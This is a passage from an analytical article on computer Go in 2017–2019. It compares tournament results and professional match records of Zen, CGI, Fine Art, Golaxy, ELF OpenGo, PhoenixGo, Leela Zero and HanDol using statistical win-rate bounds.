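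Zen's title adds very little to this, partly because of the draw. CGI's perfect first day put it in the same half of the knockout as Tianrang, while Zen and Fine Art had to meet in the other semifinal. If CGI, Zen and Fine Art were equally strong and always beat everyone else, CGI would have won the title half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If Fine Art instead had a 65% chance against each of its two rivals, Zen would still have won 18% of the time, which is close enough to 25% that its win barely helps distinguish the two explanations.

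CGI also had the better record over the two days. It won seven of its eight games and Zen won six, so CGI would have won a league in which every game counted equally.

Zen may not have played exactly the same way when it won as when it came third on the first day, because Hideki Kato changed some of its settings overnight. *Power Report (2)* (Power, 2017) credits the changes with Zen's success. They may have helped, but Zen's record is weak evidence that they did. Two wins and two losses can come in six orders, so chance alone would put both losses first one time in six.

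The hardware is also unknown. A user asked in the forum thread what the leading programs ran on, and nobody answered. The results therefore reflect software and hardware together, as at the UEC Cup.

Opinions at the time differed on which program was strongest. Power wrote that Zen could claim to be the world's top program now that AlphaGo had retired. I-Chen Wu, who led the CGI team and had hoped for third place, told the Chinese news site Sina that Fine Art was "definitely the strongest among the three". pookpooi thought the three were very close and that ranking them would take more games.

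Other tournaments give some support to Wu's view, at least as it concerns Zen. Fine Art beat Zen twice in March and once in December, which makes the score 4–1 when the two games at Ordos are included. This is not proof, since one or the other of two equal players would win at least four games out of five 38% of the time. CGI is harder to rank because it played Fine Art only once at Ordos. It had finished second to Zen at that year's Computer Olympiad, an annual contest for game-playing programs, but one more placing is not enough to rank them.

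### Kong Jie's assistant

Under the rules, the tournament winner would play one more game, on 18 August, against Kong Jie 9p, a former world champion from China. Kong could choose one of the other programs as his assistant. The winner of this game would receive 70,000 yuan, the loser 30,000 and the assisting program's team 10,000.

Kong chose CGI. This surprised pookpooi, who had been sure he would pick Fine Art despite its third place. Zen won, as Okun reported in September. The computer-go.info list of games between people and programs lists the game only as planned, with no result.

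Okun does not describe how Kong and CGI divided the work. If Kong played only CGI's moves, the game was effectively another win for Zen over CGI. If he used them only as suggestions, the team could have been stronger or weaker than CGI alone.

A professional and a program do not always make a good team. At the July 2016 conference in Vancouver, Hsieh Yi-Min 6p partnered CGI once and DarkForest twice in even games against other professionals, and lost all three. The programs were then about two stones weaker than the professionals, so they probably held Hsieh back, but by August 2017 the human may have been the weaker partner.

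The game does not belong with Zen's 16 even games against unaided professionals. Including it would change Zen's record only from 10–6 to 11–6.

### The rest of the field

The results separate the top three programs from the other nine much more clearly than from each other. The top three won all 13 of their games against the rest. Treated as one player's record, 13–0 gives a lower bound of 79% on their chance of winning such a game. That corresponds to a lead of about 235 Elo points, or roughly one amateur grade at this level.

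That bound is a little too high because CGI is counted among the leaders partly for its results. Zen and Fine Art were expected to do well before the tournament, and their 8–0 record against the other nine gives a bound of 69%.

Leela lost to all three leaders. Zen had also won all three of its games against Leela in July, in the *Hundred and thirty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017), so Leela's losses at Ordos were probably not a fluke.

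The nine lower-placed programs played 19 games among themselves, and every result fits a single order, from strongest to weakest: Tianrang, Rayn, DolBaram, AQ, Leela, Golois, Abacus, MuGo and Oracle. If each game had been a coin toss, the chance that the results would fit any single order would have been below 10%. The order is probably close to right, but each pair met at most once, so neighbours could easily be the wrong way round.

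Qualification was not fair, even though the programs had a fixed order of strength. Leela, AQ, Golois and Abacus each won two games and were tied for the last two places in the knockout. The tie was broken by the total number of wins by each program's opponents. Leela and AQ had 12, Golois 11 and Abacus 9, so one more win by any of Golois's opponents could have changed who qualified. One of AQ's two wins was against Oracle, which Golois did not get to play.

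Oracle played like a beginner. Uberdude put it below 20 kyu and thought GnuGo, which was about 5 kyu, would have been a tougher opponent. Oracle was therefore close to 30 amateur grades below the leaders. Five of the other 11 programs had a win over Oracle, which is worth almost nothing as evidence.

MuGo, which beat only Oracle, was about six months old. Its American author, Brian Lee, had worked on it alone for four months and told Okun that the tournament gave him a goal. Golois was an academic project by Tristan Cazenave in Paris. His paper *Residual Networks for Computer Go* describes a policy network of about amateur 4-dan strength. If Golois played near that level at Ordos, it was stronger than most club players, even though it finished ninth out of 12.

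DolBaram came from the generation of programs before AlphaGo. In November 2015 it had played the professional Lian Xiao 7p three times, losing with handicaps of four and five stones and winning with six. At Ordos it faced Zen, the eventual winner, in the quarterfinal. Although DolBaram was clearly outclassed, it took all four corners and reached a promising position. It then let a dead group of Zen's come back to life and lost the game.

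### How CGI caught up

CGI's progress is the best evidence from Ordos of how quickly the new methods spread. In 2015 it was a conventional tree-search program of about 2-dan strength, according to its developers at CGI Lab. That year it lost two of its three games against professionals with a six-stone handicap.

The CGI team began adding a neural network in December 2015, a month before the first AlphaGo paper. It first used data shared by the programmer Detlef Schmicker, whose network predicted 54% of moves correctly, then switched to its own training data in mid-January. The team started work on a value network in August 2016, and a year later CGI beat Zen and Fine Art on the same day.

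CGI did so with far less money than Tencent. 林 (2018), writing for CGI's university, says Tencent had spent hundreds of millions on Fine Art and the Japanese company Dwango supplied Zen with a lot of computing power. CGI's team received a donation of 6.6 million Taiwanese dollars (a little over US$200,000) spread over three years. According to the university newsletter infoman (2017), Wu told his students he would look for resources while they found the best-value GPUs and improved the methods so that the program needed fewer. The government and the chip maker Nvidia also helped.

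It is less clear how strong this made CGI against people. In June 2017 observers put it at around professional 4 or 5 dan. Within a month it was winning 70% of its games against strong professionals on a South Korean server, including some against Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fourth in the world. 林 gives a later win rate of 85% for a version on weaker hardware, and a 2–1 score against Park Junghwan. Neither article gives the number of games, so the percentages can't be used to set a lower bound. They do suggest that CGI was at or above professional level when it won its games at Ordos, and its two wins over Chou Chun-Hsun in July also support this.

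林 gives Zen and Fine Art an even higher win rate, 80 to 90%, against the world's top professionals. That may be accurate for fast online games. But Zen won only one of its three slow games against Mi, Park and Iyama in March 2017, so the version that played then is unlikely to have had a win rate above 86% in slow games.

Nineteen months after DeepMind published its method, a large company, a small Japanese team with a company's backing and a university laboratory had programs that could beat each other. Other teams' neural-network programs were well behind. AQ and Rayn, which Uberdude described as fairly new deep-learning programs, never won a game against the top three. The published design was not enough to catch the leaders, but CGI's second place shows that a team could catch them without Tencent's budget.

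## The Chinese competitions of 2018 and 2019

The results at Ordos were too close to rank Fine Art, Zen and CGI, and the next two Chinese competitions could not rank them either because Zen and CGI did not take part. Fine Art instead faced PhoenixGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Golaxy, which had all appeared since late 2017. In 2018 and 2019, it lost one final to PhoenixGo and won two against Golaxy.

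| Date | Competition | Final | Fine Art's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 April 2018 | Fuzhou, 8 programs | PhoenixGo beat Fine Art 2–1 | Second |
| June–July 2018 | Tencent's competition, 11 programs | Fine Art beat Golaxy 7–0 | First |
| 13–15 August 2018 | Second World AI Go Open, Nanning | Golaxy beat AQ | Did not enter |
| Spring 2019 | Fuzhou | Golaxy against Baduki | Not in the final |
| 21–25 August 2019 | Third World AI Go Open, Rizhao, 14 programs | Fine Art beat Golaxy 4–1 | First |

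### PhoenixGo wins at Fuzhou

The Fuzhou tournament ran alongside a women's world championship and an exhibition game in which Golaxy beat Ke Jie (Sixth Tone, *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI*, 2018). Golaxy, launched only two weeks earlier, did not play in the program tournament. Of the programs on an early list of entrants, which included Zen, CGI and Tianrang, only DolBaram took part.

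The eight programs played five Swiss rounds on the first day, with 30 minutes a side. The top four went on to semifinals, a third-place game and a final. The results below come from the forum thread *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt*, started by Vargo (2018).

| Program | Swiss wins | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | 5 | Beat TSGo, lost the final |
| PhoenixGo | 4 | Beat Leela Zero, won the final |
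| Leela Zero | 3 | Lost to PhoenixGo, beat TSGo for third place |
| TSGo | 3 | Lost to Fine Art, finished fourth |
| DolBaram | 2 | Did not qualify |
| Baduki | 2 | Did not qualify |
| HEROZ Kishin | 1 | Did not qualify |
| Golois | 0 | Did not qualify |

In each of the first day's 20 games, the program that finished the day with more wins beat the one with fewer. Some games were close, such as PhoenixGo's half-point win over TSGo and Leela Zero's 2.5-point win over DolBaram. Leela Zero lost more decisively to PhoenixGo because a very large group of its stones died.

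Fine Art beat PhoenixGo in the second round. In the final, on the second day, PhoenixGo won the first two games and took the title. The rules required all three games to be played, and Fine Art won the third, so the two programs finished the weekend 2–2 against each other.

An even split of four games is very little evidence of which program was stronger. If Fine Art had a 65% chance of winning each game, it would still win no more than two of the four 44% of the time. Even with a 90% chance per game, it would win two or fewer just over 5% of the time. At the 5% level, the weekend's results therefore do not quite rule out that Fine Art was far stronger, and they do not rule out that PhoenixGo was stronger either.

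Other evidence slightly favours Fine Art. In the thread *Another Go AI Opensourced* (Bonobo, 2018), Uberdude wrote that Fine Art had seemed a bit stronger before the tournament because it gave professionals more handicap stones. After PhoenixGo won, Uberdude thought the program might have been lucky in the games that counted, or that handicaps against people might be a poor way to compare two very strong programs.

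Both programs belonged to Tencent, but separate teams made them, apparently independently. A few engineers who worked on machine translation for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, built PhoenixGo. According to *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* (李 and 路, 2018), they followed the AlphaGo Zero paper and worked on the program alongside their translation work. They changed the training to make it more efficient and ran the self-play games on WeChat's servers when they were idle.

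By January 2018, three months after that paper came out, PhoenixGo was playing on Fox under the name BensonDarr, according to TechNode (2018). It won at Fuzhou in April. CGI, which started from the earlier design, reached the leading group about 19 months after the first AlphaGo paper. WeChat's idle servers may have given PhoenixGo far more computing power than CGI's university could afford, which would explain part of the difference. Still, PhoenixGo was built as a side project, and it took two games from Fine Art six months after the paper it was based on.

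On 11 May the team released PhoenixGo's code and trained network, which could run on a single GPU. Anyone could start from a program that had won an international title, without repeating its self-play training.

### Eleven programs in Tencent's competition

Tencent's own competition began on 23 June 2018 with a seven-round Swiss stage. Each side had 40 minutes and then ten periods of 30 seconds, under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. The table of results is from Yamashita (2018), *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June*. The last column shows the total wins of each program's opponents, which the organisers used to break ties.

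| Place | Program | Wins | Opponents' wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine Art | 7 | 27 |
| 2 | Leela Zero | 6 | 29 |
| 3 | ELF OpenGo | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | Golaxy | 4 | 29 |
| 5 | AQ | 4 | 26 |
| 6 | Octopus | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | Northern Lights | 3 | 25 |
| 8 | Baduki | 3 | 22 |
| 9 | DolBaram | 3 | 18 |
| 10 | Raynz | 2 | 24 |
| 11 | Aya | 2 | 19 |

With 11 entrants, one program sat out each round and was given a win. The opponents' totals imply that AQ and Octopus each had one such win. Each won three of the six games it played, while ELF and Golaxy each won four of seven against harder opposition. AQ and Octopus therefore did slightly worse in their games than the four-way tie suggests.

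ELF beat Golaxy, Golaxy beat AQ, and AQ beat ELF after a large race to capture stones, so their games against each other do not rank them. Three equally strong programs would produce a circle like this a quarter of the time. Leela Zero beat all three and lost only to Fine Art.

Ingo Althöfer, another member of Yamashita's mailing list, asked whether there was a real gap between the top two and everyone else. Kyle Biedermann replied that he had heard Leela Zero was running on six graphics cards and ELF on one. He also passed on a rumour that Fine Art's network was 80 blocks deep, while Leela Zero's had 40. A block is a small group of layers that repeats throughout the network.

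If the figures were right, Leela Zero's lead over ELF came partly from hardware. The ELF entry may not have been Facebook's own. According to a post in the forum thread *“Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition” June 23 + 24, 2017* (Bonobo, 2018), whose title has the wrong year, it was apparently the version Fox already ran on its server.

### From eight programs to a 7–0 final

The top eight played each other twice on Fox in July, once with each colour, to decide the four semifinalists. Leela Zero had finished second in June, but in July it lost both games to Fine Art and at least one each to ELF and AQ. It missed the semifinals, while AQ qualified.

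Fine Art lost a game to Golaxy at this stage. The game was strangely short, and Fine Art seemed to have misread a ladder. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. People can read ladders easily, but the sequence can run to dozens of moves, and a network has to estimate the outcome before the search reaches the end.

In the semifinals, Fine Art beat AQ 3–0 and Golaxy beat ELF 3–2. Fine Art then won all seven games of the final.

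Fine Art's seven straight wins put a lower bound of 65% on its chance of beating Golaxy in each game, equivalent to a lead of at least 109 Elo points. If the programs were equally strong, Fine Art would win all seven games in only one of 128 finals on average. This result is much better evidence than any single-game knockout had provided, because neither favorable pairings nor one blunder could have produced it.

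Fine Art won all 17 of its games in the Swiss stage, the semifinal and the final. The round-robin is the only stage in which it is known to have lost. The 17 wins alone would put its chance of winning a game against that mix of opponents above 84%, but including the round-robin lowers that bound.

The programs that finished behind Fine Art were much closer to each other. Golaxy and ELF won three games each against one another across the Swiss stage and the semifinal, counting their game in June. This does not prove that they were equally strong, because the score is consistent with either program having anywhere from a 15% to an 85% chance of winning a game. But Golaxy's place in the final is poor evidence that it was better than ELF, especially if ELF had only one graphics card.

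### Extra computers and misplaced stones

Yu Yamaguchi, who wrote AQ, said he had tripled its computing power for its game against Leela Zero, which AQ won. If AQ gained as much from extra hardware as AlphaGo did between two GPUs and eight, tripling its power was worth around 120 Elo points, enough to turn an even game into one that AQ would win two times out of three. The gain could easily have been larger or smaller on AQ's hardware, but the two programs were competing for a place in the semifinals, and one game might have decided which of them went through.

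The results reflect hardware as well as software, as they did at the UEC Cup and Ordos. In the thread *2024 World Artificial Intelligence Go Championship*, xela found a later event hard to take seriously for this reason. The problem matters less for dating the spread of superhuman play than for ranking programmers, because a program that beats the best human players is superhuman even if it needs many GPUs to do so.

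People also entered some moves by hand and misplaced stones. In its loss to ELF, Leela Zero played a useless ko threat one point to the left of the correct one. Uberdude at first thought this could not be a misclick, believing that the programs sent their moves to the server automatically. Later in Bonobo's thread, Uberdude reported that some games had misclicks because people relayed the moves by hand. The bad ko threat looks like a misclick, though nobody confirmed it.

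Such mistakes do not favour any program in the long run, but they bring win rates closer to 50%. If operators' mistakes decided one game in 20 at random, a program that should win 90% of its games would win 88%. That would hardly affect a 7–0 final, but a single misplaced stone could have changed the winner of a 3–2 semifinal.

A game between Golaxy and ELF ended only when a human adjudicator stepped in, because ELF had failed to detect that its group was dead. The group could have lived by capturing the Golaxy stones around it, but those stones were safe in a seki involving two kos, which ELF apparently misevaluated. The adjudicator's decision probably gave the right result, since the stones' status did not depend on who was playing. Without it, ELF could have kept playing in a lost position.

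### Entrants that shared networks and games

Leela Zero competed with a 40-block network trained by a volunteer known as bijyxo, while most people were using the project's official 15-block network. According to jokkebk, another user in Bonobo's thread, the larger network was trained on Leela Zero's self-play games and some of ELF's. When jokkebk reviewed its games with the official network, that network rated several as lost for the larger one, which went on to win them. The second place in June therefore shows how strong the unofficial network was by then, and anyone who had downloaded the standard Leela Zero that month had a weaker program.

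The six programs with at least four wins in the Swiss stage represented fewer than six separate efforts to reproduce AlphaGo. Uberdude's final table for the stage identifies one of them, Octopus, as Leela Master, a derivative of Leela Zero, and Leela Zero got part of its own strength from ELF's games.

Like Rn and Natsukaze at AI Ryusei, such entrants are not independent evidence of how many teams had caught up. Once Facebook had published ELF, a volunteer could use its games without repeating the work that produced them, so Octopus mainly shows how easily a strong program could be copied.

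Related programs also tend to make the same mistakes. If Leela Zero's training leaves it unable to read some kinds of ladder, a derivative will probably have trouble with them too. An opponent that is good at creating such ladders can beat both, so the two wins are weaker evidence of its strength than they seem.

TSGo was a similar case at Fuzhou. It entered as a Chinese program, but Uberdude described it as based on AQ, a Japanese program. Its three wins in the Swiss stage are better evidence of the strength of AQ's software than of how many Chinese teams had built a strong program.

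Even under more controlled conditions, it was hard to tell whether Leela Zero or ELF was stronger. In 2019 a user in the thread *LZ's progression* described a match between a Leela Zero network and the second version of ELF, with one side fixed at 1,600 simulations per move and the other at 3,200. The result was inconclusive, and the two were probably about equally strong at those settings.

### Golaxy without Fine Art

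Golaxy won the second World AI Go Open, held in Nanning in August 2018, and took 450,000 yuan. Fine Art, which had beaten Golaxy two or three weeks earlier, did not enter. In *2nd World AI Open Tournament* (2018), Uberdude reported that Golaxy led AQ 3–1 after four games of the final. Golaxy won its three games by resignation, the last after attacking two groups at once, and AQ won its game by half a point.

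Golaxy had also beaten AQ in June, and its combined record against AQ was 4–1. That record gives a lower bound of only 34% on Golaxy's chance of winning a game between them, so AQ could still have been as strong. Octopus came third by beating ELF, to which it had lost in June. Once again, the order of the programs ranked below Fine Art had changed within a few weeks.

A program's name did not always identify the team behind it. Leela Zero was absent from Nanning, and bijyxo, who had helped to run its entry in Tencent's competition, did not take part. According to Uberdude, discussion on the Leela Zero website suggested that a breakaway group was using the name "Super Leela".

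Golaxy was about four months old. Its developer, Beijing Thinker Technology, dates the first version to April 2018 and says the program aims to win by more points as well as to win more often. Unlike AlphaGo and Zen, it therefore should not give up points when it is ahead. The European Go Federation's *European Championship 2018 final game (Pavol vs Ilya)* explains that Golaxy estimates the margin as well as the probability of winning. This makes it more useful to people who want to know the score, but there is no sign that it helped Golaxy against Fine Art.

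### A disputed clock at Fuzhou in 2019

Fuzhou held another program tournament in spring 2019, again alongside the women's championship. In the thread *Go Seigen Cup World Women's Championship*, macelee writes that Golaxy and Baduki reached the final. The thread does not include the result.

Baduki's place there is doubtful evidence of its strength. In a preliminary round it was losing heavily to YXT, a program from the Chinese Go website Yike, but allegedly kept playing until YXT was in danger of running out of time. As Uberdude understood the rules, each program had a fixed amount of time with no overtime periods, and people placed its moves on a board. Under Chinese rules, a player can usually fill in its own territory or play hopeless stones in the opponent's without losing points, so a losing program can prolong the game.

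Another allegation was that YXT's operator had passed when the program had chosen a move, to finish the game sooner. Uberdude considered this, if true, a worse offence than Baduki's delay, and half-seriously suggested entering GnuGo at one second a move to make sure the other teams had learned to manage their clocks. Another user, ez4u, asked why organisers still used human operators when programs could exchange moves directly.

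Golaxy lost to Leela Zero at the same tournament, as Uberdude reported in *LZ's progression*, and had also lost to it in June 2018. Golaxy still reached the final of all four Chinese program competitions known to have included it.

### The 2019 rematch

Fine Art and Golaxy met again in August 2019 at Rizhao, on China's east coast. Eight of the 14 competing programs were Chinese. The others came from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Belgium, according to Power. Each side had an hour and then ten periods of 40 seconds, which was more time than in either of the 2018 competitions with known time limits.

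Go4Go lists all five games of the final. Fine Art won the first three on 24 August, lost the fourth the next day and won the fifth. Every game ended in resignation, so there are no final margins to compare.

Spectators tried to learn more from the second game, a close one that lasted more than 300 moves, by checking it with Leela Zero. In *2019 China Securities Cup World AI Open* (2019), Uberdude ran about 100,000 simulations of each of two possible moves for Golaxy. By Leela Zero's estimate, the move Golaxy chose lowered its winning chance by about five percentage points. Bill Spight then tried an online version of Leela, probably an older program than Leela Zero, which rated Golaxy's move about four points better than the alternative.

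Leela Zero also had trouble with the end of that game. With only about a dozen small moves left, it gave Fine Art a 67% chance of winning, when a program that could count the position reliably should have been almost certain of the result. Uberdude considered Golaxy generally stronger than Leela Zero, so using Leela Zero to find Golaxy's mistakes meant judging a stronger program by a weaker one. The finalists' scores are better evidence for comparing them.

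Fine Art beat Golaxy 7–0 in the first final and 4–1 in the second. These scores give no good reason to think that Golaxy was catching up, though they don't rule it out. Fine Art lost only one of the 12 games, and if their relative strength had not changed, there was still a 42% chance that the loss would fall in the second final.

Fine Art and Golaxy played three earlier games in Tencent's competition. Fine Art won their game in the Swiss stage, and Golaxy won one in the round-robin. Bonobo's thread does not give the result of the remaining game.

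| Fine Art against Golaxy | Score | Bound on Fine Art's winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| Final, July 2018 | 7–0 | At least 65% |
| Final, August 2019 | 4–1 | At least 34% |
| Both finals | 11–1 | At least 66% |
| All games with a known result | 12–2 | At least 61% |
| The same, if Golaxy won the missing game | 12–3 | At least 56% |

The best estimate of Fine Art's lead is about 310 Elo points with a count of 12–2, and about 240 with 12–3. Even on the 12–3 count Fine Art was ahead, though perhaps by as little as 40 points. No figures are available for how much hardware either program used in the finals.

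The Chinese Go Association made Fine Art the national team's training program on 23 April 2018, five days before PhoenixGo beat it at Fuzhou. Two years later the association extended the arrangement for three more years. In Xinhua's report of the extension, the former world champion Jiang Weijie said that Fine Art played at the highest level and that the team used it mainly to study openings. A player speaking at such an announcement was unlikely to criticise the program, so his praise adds little to the evidence from its 4–1 win at Rizhao.

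## The programs of 2018 and 2019 against professionals

A program could lose to Fine Art and still be as strong as the best human players. ELF OpenGo, Golaxy, PhoenixGo, Leela Zero and the Korean program HanDol all played humans in 2018 or 2019, and most of the published scores are nearly perfect. The records of opponents and conditions vary much more in quality than the scores do.

### ELF OpenGo's twenty games

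Facebook's researchers began ELF OpenGo in early 2018 to reproduce AlphaGo Zero with code and networks that anyone could use. On 2 May, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced that the program had beaten four South Korean professionals 14–0. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the final score as 20–0. The ratings below come from the team's slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* (Tian, Zitnick and colleagues).

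| Professional | World rank | Rating | ELF's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Ji-seok | 3 | 3,590 | 5–0 |
| Shin Jin-seo | 5 | 3,570 | 5–0 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 | 3,481 | 5–0 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 | 3,466 | 5–0 |

ELF ran on a single Nvidia V100 GPU, took 50 seconds a move and did not calculate during its opponents' turns. The professionals had no time limit, and each had five attempts to find a weakness. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered a significant bonus for beating the program. The usual problems with online games, short time limits and half-hearted opponents, therefore don't explain the score.

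The 14 wins put ELF's chance of winning a game above 81%. With 20 wins, this lower bound rises to 86%, still short of the 90% that the superhuman test requires. Two of the four opponents were also well outside the top ten. ELF's ten wins against Kim and Shin alone give a lower bound of 74%, which easily passes the test for top-professional level.

The opponents' ratings allow a rough correction for their strength. The four players averaged 3,527. An 86% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 317 points, so ELF's rating would be at least 3,844. A program with that rating would beat Kim 81% of the time.

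The slides also report a less famous series in which ELF won all 27 games against Taiwanese professionals, using only about 2,000 simulations a move, compared with 80,000 against the Koreans. The 27 wins give a lower bound of 89% on its win rate, but the slides don't name the opponents, who were probably weaker than the four Koreans.

The smaller search used against the Taiwanese players may make up for the difference between the two groups of opponents. Tian and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of simulations added about 200 Elo points in games between copies of the same program, and going from 2,000 to 80,000 takes a little over five doublings. The gain against people is probably smaller. But if it was at least as large as the difference between the two groups, the full-strength program would have done at least as well against the Koreans as the weaker one did against the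 Taiwanese. The combined score would then be 47–0, with a bound of 94% against the four Koreans and about 91% against Kim. Nobody tested whether the gain was that large, though the assumption seems reasonable.

The network that played these professionals was a prototype from April 2018. Facebook's engineers changed the code while it was training, so they could not reproduce it, but they released it. Their final version was about 150 points stronger than the prototype in games between programs. They inferred that the final version was also superhuman but did not test it against people.

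During the games, ELF's estimate of its own chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as misread ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those points but then lost it. The final network still made mistakes on a set of 100 ladder positions, even with four times its normal search. According to the slides by Tian and colleagues, it stayed strong by playing other moves that avoided ladders. Facebook (2019) cited this weakness as a reason not to overstate what superhuman performance means.

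### Golaxy's win over Ke Jie

Golaxy, playing Black, beat Ke Jie in 145 moves in Fuzhou on 27 April 2018. Ke was then ranked second in the world. A program rated 200 Elo points below him would still beat him about 24% of the time, so this win alone can't show that Golaxy was stronger.

Golaxy's other games are more useful evidence. According to its developer, Beijing Thinker Technology, the program had already won 28 of 30 games against professionals. It played White without komi, which gave its opponents an advantage of about half a stone. It beat players including Zhou Ruiyang, Fan Tingyu and Park Junghwan, who was then the world number one.

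A score of 28–2 gives a lower bound of 80% on the win rate under those conditions. If a stone is worth 200 to 300 Elo points, as estimated for strong players, giving up komi is a handicap of 100 to 150 points for White. The lower bound for even games against the same opponents would then be 88% to 91%.

After beating Ke, Golaxy won 40 of 41 games against other professionals, which gives a lower bound of 89% on its win rate. The company does not say whether White received komi in those games. Its list of opponents includes Shi Yue and Jiang Weijie, but also Chou Chun-Hsun, who had lost to both Zen and CGI the previous summer.

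These scores are about as good as ELF's, but the evidence is weaker because the developer compiled the record and did not report the hardware or time limits. Sixth Tone reported the same 28 wins in 30 games and dated Golaxy's launch to 12 April. If all 30 games took place between then and the game with Ke, Golaxy averaged two games a day, so many were probably fast.

### PhoenixGo and Leela Zero online

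PhoenixGo had the longest winning streak of the five programs. It played on Fox as BensonDarr from the end of January 2018 and had won more than 200 games in a row by the end of April, according to the WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. Its opponents were leading professionals, other programs and amateurs.

PhoenixGo's 200 straight wins imply that its chance of beating that mixture of opponents was above 98%. If at least one game in seven had been against the best human players, it would have passed the superhuman test. But the team didn't break down the games by opponent, so the wins against professionals can't be separated from the rest.

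Some of the games were hardly tests. *Games of BensonDarr*, a forum thread (johnsmith, 2018), includes two in which White copied Black's moves on the opposite side of the board. In the first, White did this for about 140 moves, until PhoenixGo played near the centre and won the fighting there. The thread also includes a game against Park Junghwan, but johnsmith did not know its time limits.

PhoenixGo's hardware during the streak is unclear too. The WeChat team reported that a separate test account on Fox, running on one Tesla P40 GPU, had a very high win rate against people, but again gave no number. The team described the released program as professional-level on one GPU and superhuman on several.

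Leela Zero's games are even less informative. Uberdude (2018), a British amateur 4-dan, relayed its moves to Fox by hand and described the games in *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*. The program ran on a GTX 1060, an ordinary gaming card, and started on an account ranked 3 dan. By the time the program had ten wins at 7 dan, Uberdude had made three misclicks in 48 games, one of which was a serious mistake in the opening.

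By November Leela Zero was beating accounts ranked 9 dan. One belonged to a Japanese player with 400 wins and 262 losses, whom it beat after recovering from a ladder mistake. Uberdude suspected that some of the other accounts were programs. Sixth Tone had already reported in April that many human tournaments had stopped holding preliminaries online because players at home could use a program to cheat.

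None of this establishes Leela Zero's win rate against professionals, and neither do its results against ELF. ELF beat an April 2018 version of Leela Zero in 980 of 998 games, a gap of roughly 700 Elo points, but games between programs are a poor guide to strength against people. Tian and colleagues call Leela Zero superhuman, which may well be right for later versions, but they give no games against people to support it.

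### HanDol and Lee Sedol's last match

The South Korean company NHN released the first version of HanDol in December 2017, after ten months of work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'*. Just over a year later, HanDol played five of the country's leading professionals and beat them all, the last being Shin Jin-seo, then the South Korean number one.

Five straight wins are just enough to pass the test for professional level, and would pass the top-professional test if all five players ranked around the world's top ten. They put a lower bound of 55% on the program's win rate, far below what the superhuman test requires. Shin told Aju News that he saw a big difference in judgement between himself and the program, and thought even his generation would find it hard to win.

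NHN estimated that HanDol was stronger than the 2016 version of AlphaGo but weaker than AlphaGo Zero. It could not test this in matches because DeepMind had not released either program.

Lee Sedol chose to play HanDol in his farewell match in December 2019. He had announced his retirement the month before, at 36, saying he felt helpless against programs. Park (2019) reported plans for two games in Seoul and a third in Lee's home county.

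| Game | Date | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December | Lee took two stones | Lee won in 92 moves |
| 2 | 19 December | None | HanDol won |
| 3 | 21 December | Lee took two stones | HanDol won in 181 moves |

HanDol made an early mistake in the first game, according to CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019). Lack of search does not seem to have caused its defeat, because Uberdude reported in the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (Kirby and Uberdude, 2019) that HanDol ran two million playouts on Lee's 78th move.

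HanDol also fell behind early in the third game. In the first corner fight, it rated Lee's stones as dead because it had missed a clever move that saved them. It caught up by about move 100, and Lee was far behind when he resigned.

White kept 7.5 points of komi in the third game, and probably in the first, so Lee's real advantage was about one stone rather than one and a half. HanDol won one of these two games, which is consistent with anything from a 3% to a 97% chance of winning each. If its chance was 50%, it would beat Lee in 76% to 85% of even games, depending on the value of a stone. Lee thought a good younger professional could have won the third game, and said at a press conference that HanDol was weaker than Fine Art.

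### What a human win with two stones shows

Lee's win is consistent with HanDol having superhuman strength. A program that wins exactly 90% of even games leads its opponent by 382 Elo points. A normal two-stone handicap, without komi, is worth 300 to 450 points, so the human should win between 38% and 60% of the games. If White keeps komi, as in Lee's third game, the human should still win 26% to 38%.

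A professional who receives two stones is therefore quite likely to win a single game even against a program that just passes the superhuman test. Only a long series could show that the program's lead was much smaller than two stones. But a long series of wins by the program at this handicap would show a lead that could hardly be measured in games without a handicap.

The final margin adds a little information when the players count the board. In July 2026, for example, Shin Jin-seo lost his first game against KataGo badly, won the second by 4.5 points after almost five hours, and won the third by 11.5 points. The second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

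信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. KataGo lost the second and third games to Shin, the world number one, but cut his lead by 7 points in the third. If the second game began with the same lead, KataGo cut it by 14 points in that game.

Those points are not a direct measure of how an even game would have gone. A player who is ahead can give up a few points to avoid risk, as Shin was trying to do. According to 羊城晚报, he chose a long opening sequence in the second game to settle much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. In an even game he would have had to take more chances.

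### The five records compared

The bounds in the table apply to the conditions in each row. They do not correct for the opponents' strength or for handicaps.

| Program and games | Score | Opponents | Hardware | Time | Handicap given | Bound on winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, 2018 | 20–0 | World ranks 3, 5, 23 and 30 | 1 V100 GPU | 50 seconds a move; no limit for humans | None | 86% |
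| ELF OpenGo, smaller search | 27–0 | Taiwanese professionals | 1 GPU | Unknown | Unknown | 89% |
| Golaxy, before playing Ke | 28–2 | Professionals, including world number 1 | Unknown | Unknown | No komi for White | 80% |
| Golaxy, against Ke | 1–0 | World rank 2 | Unknown | Unknown | None | 5% |
| Golaxy, after playing Ke | 40–1 | Professionals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 89% |
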